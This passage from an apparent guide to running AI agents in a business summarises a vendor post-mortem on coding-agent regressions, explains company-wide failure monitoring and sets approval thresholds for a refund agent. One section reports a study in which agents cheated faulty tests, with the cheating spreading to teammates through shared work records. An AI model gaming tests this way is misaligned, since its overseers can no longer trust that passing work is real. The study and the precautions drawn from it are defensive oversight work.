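Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding agent worse for some users. Anthropic had altered the software and instructions around the underlying models, but not the models themselves.

| Change | Dates | What happened | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent | A trial with a small share of users, within days |
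| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful | A test task with an hour's pause, before release |
| An instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell | A broader release test, before release |

Anthropic's tests had already shown that the first change slightly lowered intelligence in exchange for much less delay, so no test would have stopped it. Anthropic misjudged whether its users cared more about intelligence or speed. Complaints from users in a small trial could have revealed this before the new default reached everyone.

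The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A rule-based check could have found it on the first day by looking for resumed sessions in which reasoning kept disappearing. Users also reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, so a chart of usage per session might have given an early warning.

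The instruction about short replies had passed several weeks of testing. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The refund agent's release test of 800 attempts would detect a drop of three percentage points about two-thirds of the time, but a test of 100 attempts would usually miss it.

The faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to roll out changes gradually, test every change to the instructions more broadly, and have more staff use exactly the same version as customers.

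Companies that rely on a vendor's agent can investigate it too, but only if they save its traces. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

### Why agents fail together

The figure of 1.5 false alarms a week is calculated as if the 40 agents were separate, but real failures often have a common cause. If 30 of the agents use the same model, one update can make all 30 worse overnight. Agents may also share a block of instructions, a customer database or a payment tool. If the judge uses the same model as the agents it grades, an update can change both on the same day.

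A chart for the whole company can detect a shared fault that each agent's own chart would miss for weeks. At 50 reviews per agent, people read 2,000 runs a week and normally find about 100 failures. Suppose an update raises every agent's failure rate from 5% to 7%. A single agent's alarm would take more than seven weeks on average to sound. The company-wide total would rise to about 140, and an alarm set at 130 would sound in the first week about four times out of five. The company should also keep separate totals for the agents on each model to see which supplier to contact.

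Agents that read one another's work can also pass on bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test agents could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

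An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, though much less once the record showed an accepted cheat. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary business work. They do suggest two precautions for agents that share notes or past cases. If the refund agent learns from earlier refunds, the shop should remove the bad ones from its records rather than only mark them as wrong. It should also test agents with the shared records they will use in live work, since an agent that behaves well alone may not in a group.

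### Who is responsible, and when an agent can have more freedom

Every agent needs a named owner who knows the work. For the refund agent, this is the refunds manager, who decides what counts as a failure, reads the alarms and approves new versions. An engineer keeps the old version ready and can restore it at any hour. Support staff should be able to pause the agent's payments without asking either of them, because an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a night of wrong refunds. Someone outside the team should choose the random samples and report the failure rate, since the manager may be under pressure to show good results.

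The owner also needs a routine for reviewing traces. hamel.dev suggests looking at 10 to 20 unusual traces a week between full reviews. It recommends a full review after a change of model or instructions, an incident, or a jump in complaints. New agents need one every week until their failures follow a stable pattern, while a mature agent may need one only once a month.

Giving the agent more freedom should depend on evidence about the particular action. Suppose the shop is considering letting the agent pay refunds of up to $1,000 without approval, instead of $500. This would remove eight approvals a day. A check costs $3, and in tests with planted requests, approvers caught 60% of bad refunds. By the earlier break-even formula, checking a $1,000 refund is worthwhile only if at least 0.5% of such refunds are wrong.

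To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, the shop needs about 600 refunds in this range without a failure, which would take 75 days to collect. Because approvers miss so many bad requests, a careful reviewer has to read all 600 runs, which takes 60 hours. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.8%, and the shop should then keep the approvals.

The evidence applies to the version that produced it, so when the version changes, large refunds should go back to an approver. If a trial on copied traffic shows that the new version makes the same decisions on those refunds, the shop need not wait another 75 days before removing the approval step again. The shop also has to keep sampling refunds after it removes that step, because people who learn that nobody checks a $900 refund may start asking for more of them.
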